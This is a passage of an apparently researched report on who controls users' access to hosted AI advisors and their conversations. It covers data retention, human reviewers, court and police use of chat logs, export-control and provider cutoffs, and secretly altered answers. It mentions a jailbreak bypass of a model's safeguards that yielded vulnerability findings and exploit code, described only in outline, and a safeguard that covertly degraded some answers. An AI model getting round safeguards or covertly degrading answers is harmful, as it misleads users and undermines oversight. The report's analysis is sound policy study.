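Google must, however, give qualified competitors a one-time copy of certain data from its web index, along with some data on how people search. For five years it must also sell them search results, which a competitor may use for at most 40% of its queries in the first year and a shrinking share after that. Companies that make AI models can qualify if they plan to compete in search, so the provider of an AI advisor could receive data that Google collected from the public. AOL's release shows the risk of sharing such records. The judgment requires recipients to meet privacy and security standards, and a technical committee recommends what these should be.

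Critics doubt that this will be enough. Vaheesan (2026), in *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper*, objects that judges in this case and a separate one on advertising technology found that Google had broken the law but refused to break up the company. His employer, the Open Markets Institute, filed briefs supporting the government in both cases. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Without a Payment Ban, What Can We Expect* describes the payments Google can still make to partners as the main weakness. Mehta acknowledged that partners would have a reason to stay with Google because it can pay more. He thought the risk more acceptable now that AI companies had the money to compete, and he left open the possibility of banning payments later.

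The appeals in the Google search case are still undecided. MLex's *Google denied move to stay judgment in US DOJ search monopoly suit* (2026) reported that in May 2026 Mehta refused to pause the data sharing during the appeal, partly because the sharing was still months away. Google wants the appeals court to overturn the whole verdict, while the government and the states want it to reconsider the payment ban. Both sides asked the court to hear them as early as December 9, 2026, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*, but the court had set no date when the government filed its brief on October 21.

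### Comparing the remedies

Common-carrier rules did little to protect the privacy of telegrams. All three SHAMROCK companies were common carriers, and a 1934 federal law already restricted what they could disclose, but they handed over the telegrams anyway.

Forced sharing worked quickly on AP because its product was finished text, which it could send to one more newspaper at little cost. Google's rivals need to turn the data they receive into a good search engine, and regulators have to supervise the transfer for years. Both remedies weaken a company's hold on the market, but the new competitors have the same powers over their own customers.

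Rival networks did more than the courts to end the news cartel and Britain's advantage in cables, though it took decades. Rivals helped when they were not part of the existing arrangement, as with United Press. Telegraph customers could not avoid SHAMROCK by switching among the three companies, because all three took part in it.

Surveillance law is the only one of these remedies aimed directly at government access. It came after the scandal, and the special court works largely in secret. In 2013, leaked documents revealed that this court had approved the collection of millions of Americans' phone records. Court approval therefore doesn't ensure that the public knows about surveillance, and users of a hosted advisor would need both protections.

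### Where the comparison with an AI advisor fails

A telegraph company carried messages written by other people. If it altered one, the sender and recipient could discover the change by comparing their copies. An AI advisor writes the answer itself, so there is no original to compare it with, and a rule against altering messages would not apply. The closest equivalent to the telegraph company is a company that hosts an open-weight model, because outsiders can run the published weights themselves and compare the results with the company's answers.

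News agencies wrote the dispatches they sold, but hundreds of newspapers printed the same ones. Cooper could collect slanted reports about America because they were in print, and an editor who subscribed to two agencies could compare their versions. An advisor's private answers are harder to compare, and they may differ for reasons unrelated to steering.

Reading telegrams also took human labour, even after computers had done the first sorting, whereas an AI provider's software already processes every word of every conversation to answer it. Senders paid for telegrams by the word, so they left out most of what people now tell an AI advisor for free.

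## Court and company records of who reads users' conversations

How long an AI provider keeps a conversation depends mostly on the type of account. On a personal ChatGPT account, OpenAI keeps every chat until the user deletes it, then removes it from its servers within 30 days in most cases. It removes temporary chats on the same schedule. OpenAI may keep deleted and temporary chats longer if it has banned the account or the law requires it. Anthropic also promises to erase deleted Claude conversations within 30 days in most cases, according to the Daily Herald's *Your boss, tech companies and police can read your chatbot conversations*.

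Companies may keep conversations much longer if they use them for training or have people review them. Since changing its terms in 2025, Anthropic has kept conversations for up to five years if the user lets the company train models on them. Under its 2025 privacy notice for Gemini, Google deleted saved activity after 18 months unless the user chose another period. It kept chats for up to three years if human reviewers had seen them, even when the user deleted the originals.

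On a workplace account, the employer may also be able to read conversations. Anthropic gives some administrators tools to see employees' chats and files. Business contracts often forbid the provider to train on what employees type, and some large customers get "zero data retention", under which the provider doesn't store their conversations. Even under this arrangement, Anthropic keeps the results of its safety filters and can hold flagged content for up to two years. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic offers zero data retention on personal accounts.

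### Thirty days for Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 Anthropic stopped offering zero data retention for its most capable models, including Claude Fable 5. According to its *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models*, it would keep all prompts and answers for 30 days on every platform that offered these models. Anthropic said the reason was safety, and promised to log its staff's access to the data and not to train on it or use it for anything unrelated to safety. OpenAI and Microsoft already kept ordinary API traffic for up to 30 days to look for abuse, but business customers could apply for an exemption.

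The rule also applied when another company hosted the model. According to AWS documentation, Amazon's cloud service offers some models only to customers who let it retain their data and share it with the model's developer. A business that had chosen Amazon so that Anthropic would never hold its data could no longer use Fable 5 on those terms. In lebovic's forum thread, *Anthropic requires 30 day data retention for Fable and Mythos*, one commenter pointed out that Anthropic had promised deletion after 30 days only in "almost all cases". The commenter added that the retained traffic from a programming agent can amount to a company's entire codebase.

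In September, Anthropic relaxed its data retention requirement after business customers objected. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) describes a planned system called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, under which customers would store the data themselves or with approved cloud companies. Until it was ready, eligible businesses could use the models with no retention. The headline slightly overstates the change, because 30-day retention remained the default for Fable 5.1 unless Anthropic had expressly authorised an exception, according to Anthropic's *Turn on data retention for a Workspace*. Large customers could negotiate for that exception, but members of the public with personal accounts could not.

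A serious reason to keep logs is that a safety filter that checks one conversation at a time can miss a scheme spread over many accounts and several weeks. In October 2026 OpenAI reported banning accounts behind Russian and Iranian influence campaigns (The Record, "OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT"). The Russian operators ran a front research centre in Latin America and used ChatGPT to fake leaked documents. The Iranian operators invented seven journalists, and about a dozen outlets published or republished nearly 100 articles under their names. OpenAI probably could not have connected all this activity without stored conversations.

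The example supports keeping some logs to investigate abuse, but doesn't show how much is needed. OpenAI chose which cases to publish, and outsiders can't tell whether a week of logs would have been enough. Anthropic's planned system suggests that the provider needn't always hold the copy.

### Human readers

Providers also employ people to read conversations that no filter has flagged. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) reports, based on leaked documents, that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations, sometimes whole ones, and rate the replies. One aim was to make ChatGPT less flattering to its users. Someone who worked with the prompts told Cox that users wouldn't imagine a contractor analysing their chats.

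The contractors don't see usernames, but they do see a summary of the user's stored memory, which sometimes shows what the person has used ChatGPT for and roughly where they may live, according to Constantin (2026), in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*. OpenAI first runs software that removes personal details, but acknowledges that it can miss unusual identifiers, the same weakness that AOL's release of search logs exposed.

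OpenAI didn't answer when reporters asked where it told users about human readers, but it pointed to a help page after the story was published. Anthropic confirmed that it uses human review for people who switched on the relevant setting, and Google tells Gemini users in a notice that humans review some saved chats. In Europe, a company that removes usernames from chats probably still has to tell users about human readers. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in September 2025 that the duty to inform applies when a company collects the data, whether or not the recipient could identify anyone.

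Two ChatGPT users filed a proposed class action over the practice in September 2026. They allege that OpenAI misled them about privacy because "strangers" at outside companies review millions of conversations without users' consent, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*. A separate suit filed in May accuses OpenAI of disclosing queries to Meta and Google through tracking code on its website (Top Class Actions, 2026). The claims in both suits are still unproven.

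Even several million reviewed conversations would be a tiny share of ChatGPT's traffic, so a contractor is unlikely to read any particular chat. Someone is more likely to read a chat about violence, because OpenAI's software scans for dangerous behaviour and sends what it flags to human reviewers.

### Civil lawsuits

*The New York Times* sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in December 2023, and other publishers brought similar claims. The publishers wanted ChatGPT's logs to see how often it reproduced their articles, and they feared that users who got around a paywall would delete the evidence. In May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve conversations it would otherwise have deleted. The order affected more than 400 million users, almost none of whom were involved in the case. If one of them deleted a chat about a medical test that summer, it disappeared from their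 screen but OpenAI kept a copy.

One user asked to join the case and called the order a mass surveillance programme. Wang denied the request, saying the order only required a private company to preserve data for a lawsuit. OpenAI's duty to preserve new conversations ended that September, but the data it had already saved remained available for the case.

The publishers also asked for the content of 120 million conversations, and OpenAI offered a random sample of 20 million. It later proposed to search the sample itself and hand over only the relevant chats, arguing that more than 99.99% of the sample had nothing to do with the case. But Wang ordered it to produce all 20 million, with identifying details removed, because even conversations that didn't copy an article could bear on OpenAI's defence that its use of the articles was fair. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in January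 2026. He thought the sampling, the removal of identifying details and a confidentiality order protected users well enough.

In this case, a private company obtained the conversations of strangers who were not suspected of wrongdoing. OpenAI had resisted, so a provider may have to hand over existing logs even when it wants to protect its users.

OpenAI also resisted disclosure in the lawsuits over the shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, but those suits concerned its own conduct. In February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people there. OpenAI had banned the shooter's ChatGPT account in June 2025 without telling the police, and the shooter had opened another. Survivors, victims' families and the provincial government sued OpenAI for negligence in California. On December 3, 2026, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ordered the shooter's chat logs released on December 8, except for conversations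 about weapons and explosives and narrow redactions, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026).

OpenAI had asked the judge to keep all the logs sealed, citing Canadian privacy law and the police investigation. Corley noted that the police had made no such request and that the province opposed sealing. A central issue in the lawsuits is how ChatGPT answered someone who presented herself as a minor with mental health problems. Without a stored record, the families would have had trouble proving what it told her. Logs can therefore expose a provider's behaviour as well as a user's. That is a reason to keep them besides catching abusers, and it would apply equally if a provider had slanted its advice.

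Corley also found that OpenAI had not shown that the Stored Communications Act applied to ChatGPT. This 1986 law restricts when companies that carry or store electronic messages may disclose their contents, and sets rules for government demands for them. Her finding concerned only what OpenAI had shown in this dispute. If other courts held that the law doesn't cover AI conversations, users would depend more on the Constitution and on the provider's own promises.

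### Police and prosecutors

In August 2026, The Washington Post reported that it had found chatbot logs cited in 12 US court cases over two years (Waldvogel and De Vynck, 2026, *They confided in ChatGPT. Their secrets ended up in court*). The true number is probably higher, because the newspaper relied on public records and local news, and police and civil litigants don't have to present in court all the evidence they obtain.

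Many of these logs came from the user's own device rather than the provider. In Missouri, police suspected a student of damaging 17 cars, and he agreed to let them search his phone. They found that on the night of the damage he had asked ChatGPT whether anyone could know it was him. He later pleaded guilty. In Michigan, a tyre salesman was in a dispute with a former employer, and his lawyer volunteered a search of his devices. The search turned up questions about whether Yahoo could recover a deleted email, and a judge awarded the employer some of its legal fees. Preventing the provider from reading users' queries wouldn't have protected either man, because anyone who can unlock a phone can read the chats displayed on it.

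Police can also get a warrant for a user's device. The financial executive Bradley Heppner learned that he was under investigation for fraud and discussed possible defences with Claude. Agents found the conversations when they searched his devices, and Heppner argued that they were privileged, like letters to a lawyer. A federal judge in New York disagreed in February 2026, because Claude isn't a lawyer and Heppner's lawyers hadn't asked him to consult it. A jury convicted him in May. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has argued that the law should protect conversations with AI as it protects those with doctors and lawyers.

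A warrant served on the provider can identify an unknown person from the words they typed, which a search of a phone can't do. Thomas Brewster reported in *Forbes* in October 2025 on what was then the first known federal warrant for a ChatGPT user's data. An undercover agent had been talking online to a suspected administrator of child-abuse websites, who mentioned using ChatGPT and shared two harmless prompts with the answers. Investigators asked OpenAI who had entered the prompts. They had already gathered enough from the man's other remarks to identify him, so they didn't need OpenAI's data to do so. But the same method would work on a leaked memo or an anonymous pamphlet drafted with ChatGPT.

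OpenAI publishes counts of the government requests it receives. Waldvogel and De Vynck report that it disclosed data from more than 80 accounts in the second half of 2025, over four times as many as in the same months of 2024. OpenAI has roughly 800 million weekly users, so this is about one account in ten million. Investigators are still learning what the logs contain. ABC 17 News lists chat histories among the evidence in a Los Angeles arson case and several murder cases, and quotes a cybersecurity expert who calls them a "treasure trove" for police.

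The provider can also report users to the authorities without being asked. OpenAI notifies police when a human reviewer decides that a chat indicates "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". In 2026 it alerted the FBI to a Florida man who had spent months telling ChatGPT how he would rape and kill his ex-girlfriend, and who had also been sending her anonymous texts. He pleaded guilty in August. OpenAI also passed on a warning about a man in Brazil who wanted to hire someone to kill him and his eight-year-old son, and Brazilian police arrested him.

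After Tumbler Ridge, OpenAI faced criticism for reporting too little and promised to be more proactive. More reports will probably prevent some violence, but they will also bring the police to some people who were writing fiction or venting. Nobody outside the company can estimate how many, because OpenAI declined to tell the Post how often it reports users, and its count of government requests excludes these referrals. Published figures for another kind of report made without a government request suggest that this count could omit many disclosures. In the first half of 2025, OpenAI made about 75,000 legally required reports of suspected child sexual abuse material to the US clearing house for such reports.

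### The sale of Character.AI

Character.AI lets users talk to invented characters, whom many treated as friends or therapists. The company filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 and put its platform, including users' chats, up for auction. The data covered more than 21 million US accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors, according to a press release by California's attorney general that Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Sale* (2026) summarises. Each chat was linked to a user's profile, and the data also included internet addresses and the risk scores the company had given users it flagged.

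The attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia asked the bankruptcy court to reject the sale or change its terms (Giella, 2026, *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*). They pointed out that Character.AI had promised users never to sell their personal information. A week before the auction, the only disclosed bidder was a company set up the day before Character.AI picked it (Constantin, 2026, *Character.AI 'promised users they would never sell' data, AGs say*). Under US bankruptcy law, a court can still approve a sale that conflicts with the company's privacy policy after an independent ombudsman has examined it.

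Character.AI announced in "Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction" that a buyer had won the auction in early December with a bid of just over $32 million, which still needs the court's approval. User data will move with the service, except for the accounts and data of under-18s. Even if none of the price were for the software or the brand, it would come to about $1.50 per US account.

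The public pressure seems to have helped the minors. An adult who confided in one of the characters in 2024 trusted a particular company and its privacy policy, but had no say in who would hold the conversation two years later. OpenAI and Anthropic are not in such trouble, but creditors or a new owner could acquire the records of any provider that keeps them.

### What millions of conversations reveal together

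Providers have published studies of their own logs, which give some idea of what they can learn from conversations in bulk. *How People Use ChatGPT*, a 2025 study by Aaron Chatterji and colleagues, counted ChatGPT's users and examined what they talked about. It used a random sample of over a million conversations. Software removed personal details, and language models then sorted the messages into categories, so no researcher read them. The sample left out minors, deleted chats and people who had refused to let OpenAI train on their data.

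By July 2025, ChatGPT users were sending about 18 billion messages a week, and over 70% had nothing to do with work. About 1.9% concerned relationships or personal reflection and 5.7% asked about health, fitness, beauty or self-care, which at that volume is around 340 million and one billion messages a week. The researchers also matched about 130,000 users to outside data on their jobs and education, reporting results only for groups of at least 100 people. Educated users in well-paid professions were more likely to use ChatGPT for work.

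*Clio: Privacy-Preserving Insights into Real-World AI Use* (2024) describes Clio, a tool Anthropic built for the same purpose. A model first summarises each conversation, leaving out names and other private details. Clio then groups similar summaries, discards groups with too few users and has a model label each remaining group. An analyst can then browse topics without opening a chat. In a million Claude conversations, the largest topic was building websites and apps, at about 10%. Elderly care came up unusually often in conversations in Japanese.

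Clio also supports the safety argument for logging conversations. Anthropic used it to find and remove a network of accounts producing spam to manipulate search engines. The individual conversations looked harmless, but the pattern across accounts was obvious.

Outsiders have nothing comparable. In 2025 The Washington Post analysed some 47,000 ChatGPT conversations, as Above the Law's *Washington Post Analysis Shows We Are Talking Too Much* notes, but it had to rely on ones that users had made public through shared links. In their own studies, OpenAI and Anthropic chose to hide individuals from their researchers and to publish only harmless totals. These precautions were sensible, but the companies can relax them, and OpenAI's contractors read conversations in full.

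### Demands and uses that stay secret

US agencies can make national security demands that a provider is not allowed to disclose. With a national security letter, the FBI can require a company to hand over basic customer records, such as a name and length of service, without asking a judge. For the FBI to get the content of messages, the special court that Congress created after the SHAMROCK scandal must generally issue an order or approve a programme. The company may publish the number of such demands only in wide bands, such as 0 to 249, so a provider that received none can report the same band as one that received 200.

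In the best-documented fight over such a demand, Yahoo refused in 2007 to hand over foreign users' emails without individual warrants. The US government threatened to fine it $250,000 a day, and Yahoo complied after losing its appeal in 2008. Most of the records weren't made public until 2014. If an AI provider received a similar order today and followed the law, its users might not hear of it until the 2030s. The Chinese provider DeepSeek stores its app's conversations in China, where a 2017 law requires organisations to support the state's intelligence work.

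Court files contain even less about what a provider's own staff do with users' conversations. A manager who looked up what a rival's employees were asking would need no warrant and have no reason to publish the result. Anthropic's promise to log its staff's access could help deter this, but Anthropic keeps that log itself.

A case at Twitter suggests that such misuse can stay hidden for a long time. In 2014 and 2015, two employees used their access to look up critics of the Saudi government, and one of them viewed the data of more than 6,000 accounts. US prosecutors charged both in 2019. The employee who had viewed the 6,000 accounts had left for Saudi Arabia, and a jury convicted the other in 2022.

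## Cases in which access was cut off or restricted

On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to block foreigners from using its two newest models, released three days earlier, and Anthropic responded by switching both off for everyone. Claude Fable 5 had been open to the public. Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, had been available only to a small group of partners for cyber defence. Most customers regained access on July 1. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a client note from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, describes the order as the first known use of US export controls against a particular AI model.

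### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic received the order at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday, in a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. He required a licence before any foreign national could use either model and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Americans lost access too, because Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

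US export controls usually apply to published lists of goods and technologies. But the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs them, can also write privately to one company, requiring it to get a licence for a particular item. This "is informed" letter takes effect at once, without public consultation. BIS had used these letters before to block sales of advanced chips to China. The controls also apply within the United States, because giving controlled technology to a foreigner there can count as an export to that person's home country.

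It is doubtful that using a hosted model counts as an export, because the user only sends and receives text while the weights stay on the provider's servers. BIS has treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, which calls the order's legal backing "novel and uncertain". Lutnick had also justified restricting every foreigner by citing a regulation about military-intelligence users in certain countries, such as Russia and China. The government could reply that foreign laboratories can copy a model's abilities through distillation, which means asking it huge numbers of questions and training their own model on the answers.

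In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein (2026) found the legal framework plausible on its face, because an answer that helps someone carry out a cyberattack might count as controlled technology. He was less sure that the law covers all foreign use of a model. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that existing law did not already cover it.

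Lutnick's letter didn't explain why these models were dangerous. Early coverage, such as *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models* (Stanciuc, 2026), linked the order to a bypass of Fable 5's safeguards posted on X on June 10. Anthropic later traced it to a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way past the safeguards and got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that the government had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model and that Anthropic had refused. He considered the bypass serious enough to help someone make a working cyber weapon.

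Anthropic objected to both the evidence and the procedure in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It said the government had described the problem only verbally, and argued that other public models could find the same minor flaws without any bypass. It added that nobody can yet make a model's safeguards perfect, so applying this standard across the industry would stop almost every new release. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but says it should do so under a statute and through a fair and transparent process.

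Two weeks of testing supported its first argument. Anthropic said every model it tried, including its own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the code in Amazon's report. Anthropic had a large financial stake in that result, and the government hasn't published evidence that would let outsiders check it. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the order was based on the department's own evaluation of the risks. He confirmed that other departments had not reviewed it and said the rules didn't require them to.

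All of Anthropic's other models stayed available, including Claude Opus 4.8, so someone asking about sleeping pills would have lost very little. Companies that had built Fable 5 into their software had more trouble, because they had to find every place where a program called the model and choose a replacement. Legion LegalTech, a Californian legal software company with developers in Canada, sued the government on June 23. It called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential", according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). That seems exaggerated for models that had been on sale for three days. Britain's AI Security Institute also lost access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 while it was testing them for dangers.

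Members of Congress from both parties wanted to know the basis for the order. In the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), four of them asked Lutnick whether other models had the same capability, whether Anthropic had been given a chance to fix the problem, and who could decide to restore access. They set a deadline of June 26.

On that day the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The government lifted the controls on both models on June 30. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for and deal with security risks, report malicious activity to the government, and work with officials on procedures for releasing future models. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls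 if Anthropic broke these promises or circumstances changed, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). Anthropic also offered the government earlier access to new models, along with computing power for testing them.

Fable 5 was a little more restrictive when it returned. Anthropic had trained a new filter that stopped the method in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time but also blocked more harmless programming requests. When the filter blocked a request, the user would see a notice and get an answer from Opus 4.8 instead. Legion dropped its lawsuit once access was restored, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), a notice from Spencer Fane, the firm of Legion's lawyers. The courts therefore had no occasion in that case to decide whether the order was legal.

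### Other restrictions by governments

In late June 2026, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 models to vetted partners at the government's request. OpenAI objected that such a process shouldn't become "the long-term default", according to *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them*. The public kept the models it already had. The delay was over by August, when OpenAI made a version of GPT-5.6 the default for free users.

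Italy's data protection authority used privacy law instead. On March 31, 2023, it announced an emergency order that stopped OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy. It objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting personal data to train its models, told people too little about this, and didn't check users' ages. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in the country and refunded subscribers. It restored service on April 28, after publishing more information, adding an age check and giving Europeans a form for objecting to the use of their data in training. Unlike Lutnick, the Italian regulator published its reasons and then its conditions for ending the ban, so the public could judge whether OpenAI had met them.

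### Restrictions by providers

OpenAI has never supported ChatGPT or its API in mainland China, but many Chinese developers used the API anyway. In June 2024, OpenAI warned them by email that it would start blocking traffic from unsupported regions on July 9. Chinese AI companies immediately offered developers discounts and help with switching to their models. Microsoft's cloud service continued to sell OpenAI's models to eligible business customers in China.

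Anthropic already restricted the use of its services in regions it did not support. In September 2025 its *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* extended the restrictions to companies more than 50% owned by firms based in those regions, wherever the companies operated. A subsidiary in Singapore with a Chinese parent, for example, would lose access. An executive told the *Financial Times* that this could cost Anthropic revenue in the "low hundreds of millions of dollars", according to Outlook Business' *Anthropic Bars Companies Majority-Owned by Chinese Entities from Buying its AI Services*.

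Russian media reported in November 2026 that Anthropic was about to extend its ban to employees of Russian companies, even those working abroad. Meduza's *Russian media outlets are reporting a 'new' Claude AI ban* (2026) corrected these reports. Anthropic's updated usage policy took effect on November 12, but the list of supported regions hadn't changed since May, and Anthropic called the new wording a clarification. The rules exclude people physically in an unsupported region, companies registered there and their employees anywhere in the world, and companies controlled by people or organisations there.

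None of these rules mentions citizenship, but in October some Claude users reported that Anthropic had closed their accounts as soon as they uploaded a Russian passport for an identity check. One was a Russian living on a four-year visa in New Zealand, a supported country. He had paid for his subscription two days earlier. Others lived in Georgia and Armenia. Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026) reports that one user could still export his chats but failed to get his account back on appeal. A user in Georgia was told by letter that he had broken the usage policy, but not how.

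These reports come from the users themselves, and Anthropic hadn't commented on them. Some of the people may have worked for Russian companies or connected from Russia, either of which would break the published rules. Some users with Chinese passports passed the same check, which is evidence against a simple ban by nationality. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* (2026), connecting from an unsupported region can trigger an identity check. Anthropic may therefore have already suspected these users, with the passport only confirming the suspicion.

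In June, Anthropic announced that from July 8 it might ask users of its personal plans to prove their identity. Techzine's *Anthropic may require identity verification for Claude use* (2026) suggested that this could help it bring back Fable 5 for Americans. The controls ended before the new policy began, but a provider that can check passports could obey a future order to restrict access by nationality by cutting off only foreigners. They have less influence in Washington than the American customers who lost access in June.

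Providers can also cut off the companies that build products on their models. In June 2025 Windsurf, which made a programming tool, lost almost all its direct access to Claude with less than five days' notice. OpenAI was reportedly about to buy Windsurf. Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan said it would be odd for Anthropic to sell Claude to OpenAI, and also mentioned a shortage of computing power. Windsurf's customers could still use Claude if they had their own API account with Anthropic. The sale to OpenAI fell through, and Windsurf regained full access in July after another company, Cognition, agreed to buy it.

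*AI Neutrality* (2026), a report from Vanderbilt University, argues that providers have a conflict of interest because they sell models to companies that compete with their own apps. It proposes a duty to treat those customers neutrally, similar to the rules that stop internet companies from favouring some websites. The Supreme Court imposed a similar duty on the Associated Press in 1945. A neutrality rule might have protected Windsurf, although Anthropic could still have cited its lack of computing power.

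OpenAI tightened its control over intermediaries in October 2026. From November 20, services that give other people direct access to its models need its approval, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Set Different Rules for AI Model Access* (2026). The rule applies to model routers and gateways, which let customers reach many companies' models through a single account. Apps that only use an OpenAI model for their own features don't need approval. Approved services must maintain safeguards like OpenAI's and investigate suspected abuse. They must also share bans, so that a user banned from one service can't return through another, according to *OpenAI"招安"孙宇晨* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu.

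Huxiu also suspects a commercial motive. Some Chinese intermediaries use pools of cheap accounts and charge as little as 5% of OpenAI's official price. One of them, b.ai, has more than two million users and lets them log in and pay anonymously, which would make it hard to meet a duty to investigate abuse. The rule may benefit large intermediaries that win approval, because it would remove some of their cheapest competitors.

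The table compares the cases from the user's side.

| Case | Notice | Duration | People affected | Appeal | Substitutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 2026 | None to users | 19 days for most | All users of both models | Anthropic negotiated; one customer sued | Older Claude models, rival services |
| GPT-5.6 delay, 2026 | Announced at the limited launch | Some weeks | Everyone except vetted partners | None for users | Earlier OpenAI models |
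| ChatGPT in Italy, 2023 | None to users | Four weeks | Users in Italy | OpenAI could answer the regulator or go to court | Other chatbots |
| OpenAI's API in China, 2024 | About two weeks | Still in force | Developers in unsupported regions | None announced | Chinese models, Microsoft's cloud |
| Anthropic's ownership rule, 2025 | None in the announcement | Still in force | Companies with owners in unsupported regions | None announced | Chinese and open-weight models |
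| Bans after passport checks, 2026 | None, according to users | Indefinite | Unknown | To Anthropic; at least one failed | Other providers |
| Windsurf, 2025 | Under five days | About six weeks | Windsurf's customers | Private negotiation | Own API account, other models |
| OpenAI's approval rule, 2026 | 30 days | Still in force | Routers, gateways and their customers | Apply to OpenAI for approval | Direct access to OpenAI, other models |

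Most users could switch to an alternative within a day, though it was often weaker or less convenient. Open-weight models that people had already downloaded would have kept working in every case. Appeals were much less useful. Anthropic could negotiate with the Commerce Department and Legion could hire lawyers, but the Russian in New Zealand could appeal only to the company that had closed his account.

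### Usage limits and paid plans

Access to the best advice also depends on price and usage limits. When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic let subscribers on its main paid plans spend up to half their weekly allowance on it until July 7. After that they had to buy credits, so those who couldn't afford them lost access again after a week, for a reason unrelated to security.

These limits are milder than a ban because they apply to everyone on a plan, appear in a published announcement and leave users with another model. Running a large model is expensive, so a provider has to ration it somehow. But the limits can still create a large gap between what rich and poor users can ask, and a provider can tighten them gradually without provoking the protest that a shutdown would.

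A provider can also use filters to restrict access by subject. Anthropic set Fable 5's cybersecurity filters to block some requests it knew were probably harmless, to leave a margin for error. Someone checking their own website for weaknesses may get a less capable model because their question resembles an attacker's. Fable 5 told users when this happened, so they could at least rephrase the question or go elsewhere.

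### Arguments over security

In the June suspension, Anthropic withdrew a model worldwide within hours, which shows the main security advantage of hosting. If the bypass had been as dangerous as Sacks believed, the withdrawal could have prevented serious attacks. Anthropic justifies its regional rules differently, arguing that Chinese law can force companies to share data or help the intelligence services wherever they operate, and that these companies could use Claude's answers for distillation. Anthropic's willingness to lose revenue makes this reason more credible, although the rules also hinder its Chinese competitors. OpenAI's shared bans address a practical weakness, because closing an account achieves little if its owner can buy access from an anonymous intermediary the same day.

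Critics replied that the June order did nothing for security, because attackers could use other models that found the same flaws, while people defending computer systems lost a better tool. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* quotes a security researcher who reviewed the findings and called the government's response an "own goal". Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, whose author supports government oversight of AI, objects to the use of export controls. The White House had chosen a voluntary system for reviewing new models ten days before the order, but then turned to export controls, which act faster and are harder to challenge.

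Politics may also have played a part in the June order, though the public evidence is inconclusive. Earlier in the year, the Defense Department labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the military use Claude for surveillance or autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict comparable models similarly. But two weeks later the government asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6, which fits a general worry about cyberattacks better than a grudge against one company.

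The order probably affected more than two models. Kessler told Congress that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they ignore the voluntary system. This is close to what Pettit means by standby control, because a provider that has seen a rival lose its best product overnight may agree to a request without an order. Some European lawmakers saw their own position similarly, calling Washington's power a "kill switch" and arguing that the European Union needs AI that the United States can't turn off.

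### Gaps in the record

Reported cases overrepresent sudden shutdowns of popular products. When Fable 5 disappeared, every customer could see it, and reporters covered it the same evening. The account closures are harder to study. They became known because a few people posted about them on Reddit, X and Telegram, and Anthropic hasn't published how many accounts it closed after a passport check. Users who had connected from Russia against the rules had little reason to draw attention to themselves.

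The public may never learn of restrictions imposed before a launch. "Is informed" letters are confidential, and this one became public because Anthropic announced it and Bloomberg obtained a copy. If a provider received such a letter about an unreleased model and quietly cancelled the release, users wouldn't know they had lost anything. They also might not notice if a provider kept a model online but secretly made some of its answers worse. The larger number of documented cutoffs therefore doesn't prove that providers refuse access more often than they change answers.

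## Cases in which providers changed answers or models without telling users

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, with a safeguard that secretly made some answers worse. The safeguard applied to requests for help developing the most advanced language models. Anthropic described it on page 13 of the model's system card, a 319-page document about tests and risks. Users who read that page knew the safeguard existed but couldn't tell whether it had affected a particular answer.

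### The hidden safeguard in Fable 5

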